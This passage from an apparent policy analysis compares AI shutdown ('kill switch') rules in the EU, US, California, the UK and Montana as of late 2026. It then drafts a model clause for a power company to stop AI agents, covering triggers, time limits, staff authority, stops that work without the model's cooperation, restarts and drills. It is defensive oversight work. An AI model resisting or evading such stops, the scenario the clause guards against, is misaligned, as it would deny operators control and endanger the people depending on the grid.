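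Ministers were open to some new powers over AI. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection could reveal that a developer's stop doesn't work, but the developer would still need a working one.

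More generally, a House of Lords committee found that the bill did not go far enough on security standards and urged ministers to give regulators the resources to enforce them, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24. A last-resort power is unlikely to become law because the government opposes it.

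### Comparing the answers

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Question | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposals | British amendment | Montana's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 | Bill before the House | Recommendations for a future bill | Proposal that the government opposes | Law |
| Scope | High-risk systems, which must halt in a safe state | The largest developers' models | Large developers' models | Data centres and the AI systems in them | AI that controls critical infrastructure |
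| Trigger | Reason to think the system may be dangerous | A covered incident that has occurred | An emergency that the company fails to contain | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk | None |
| Speed | No time limit | No time limit | "Immediate", with no number of minutes | No time limit | No time limit |
| Authority | The deployer's staff | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company first, then the state | A government minister | Left to the operator |
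| Reach | The system, with no mention of pending instructions | The model and users' access to it | The model | One AI system or a whole facility | Left to the operator |
| Side effects | The safe state should limit them | The Secretary must consider them | For a future bill to settle | Conditions for reopening | Left to the operator's policy |
| Proof | Usually the provider's own assessment | An audit after an order | A demonstration and independent checks | Regular exercises | None |

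Even if all five rules applied to the power company and its suppliers, the company could comply and still take 12 minutes to stop its agent. By then 3,600 homes would have lost power, not counting those cut off by instructions still waiting at substations. Legislators may be right not to set a single time limit in a law that covers many industries. They could instead require each operator to state how much harm it can tolerate, calculate a stop time from that, and prove to its regulator that it can stop the system in that time. A grid regulator could then reject a limit that was too generous, much as the SEC penalised Merrill Lynch for order limits that could not stop anything.

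Until such a law exists, an operator can adopt the requirement itself, and a regulator can make it a condition of a licence. The operator also has to write the supplier's duties into its contracts, because an internal rule does not bind a vendor or a model developer.

### A model clause for an infrastructure operator

The numbers in this clause suit the power company. Another operator would have to calculate its own, and would need a different safe state.

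**Shutdown of AI agents**

1. **Scope.** This clause covers every AI agent that can change the state of the network, whoever developed its model. One decision by one person must be enough to stop a single task, a single agent or all agents. An agent has stopped when it can take no further action, none of its instructions is pending, and a named engineer has taken charge of each unfinished sequence at a hold point.

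2. **Trigger.** The control system must reject any instruction outside the approved job. It must suspend an agent that keeps sending such instructions or that sends more than 120 instructions in an hour. If the control system lacks the data to check an instruction, it must reject the instruction. Staff may stop an agent on suspicion alone.

3. **Speed.** No more than five minutes may pass between an agent's first harmful action and its last, and no fault in an agent may cut off more than 1,500 homes. The operator must shorten the time limit if an agent becomes able to do harm faster. Where a single instruction could endanger life, the operator must block it in advance.

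4. **Authority.** Any engineer on duty may order a stop without asking permission. A manager may request a restart but may not cancel the stop. The operator must not discipline anyone for a stop ordered in good faith. If a supplier or a public authority orders a stop, the engineer on duty must carry it out within the time allowed and may choose the safest way to do so.

5. **Reach.** The stop must work without the cooperation of the model or any supplier. It must cover the agent's sub-agents, scheduled jobs, credentials and pending instructions on every system the agent can use. A second, physical control must work if the first fails. The vendor and the model developer must answer an emergency call within ten minutes at any hour, and must cut off the operator's agents on request.

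6. **Side effects.** The operator must have enough trained staff on duty to bring every sequence to a hold point within 15 minutes, and must not let agents run more sequences than those staff can take over. Software must not automatically reverse an agent's earlier actions. Before a restart, the operator must record the cause of the stop, or record that the cause is unknown, and check the state of the network. Two people must approve the restart, and the agent must begin by proposing actions for engineers to carry out.

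7. **Proof.** The operator must test the stop automatically every night on a test copy of the agent. An inspector who is independent of the vendor and of the agent's managers must hold four unannounced drills a year, at least one of them at night or on a holiday, and must give the regulator the original logs. The operator must hold another drill before giving a new model its normal permissions. After a failed drill, the agent may only propose actions until the operator passes a new one.
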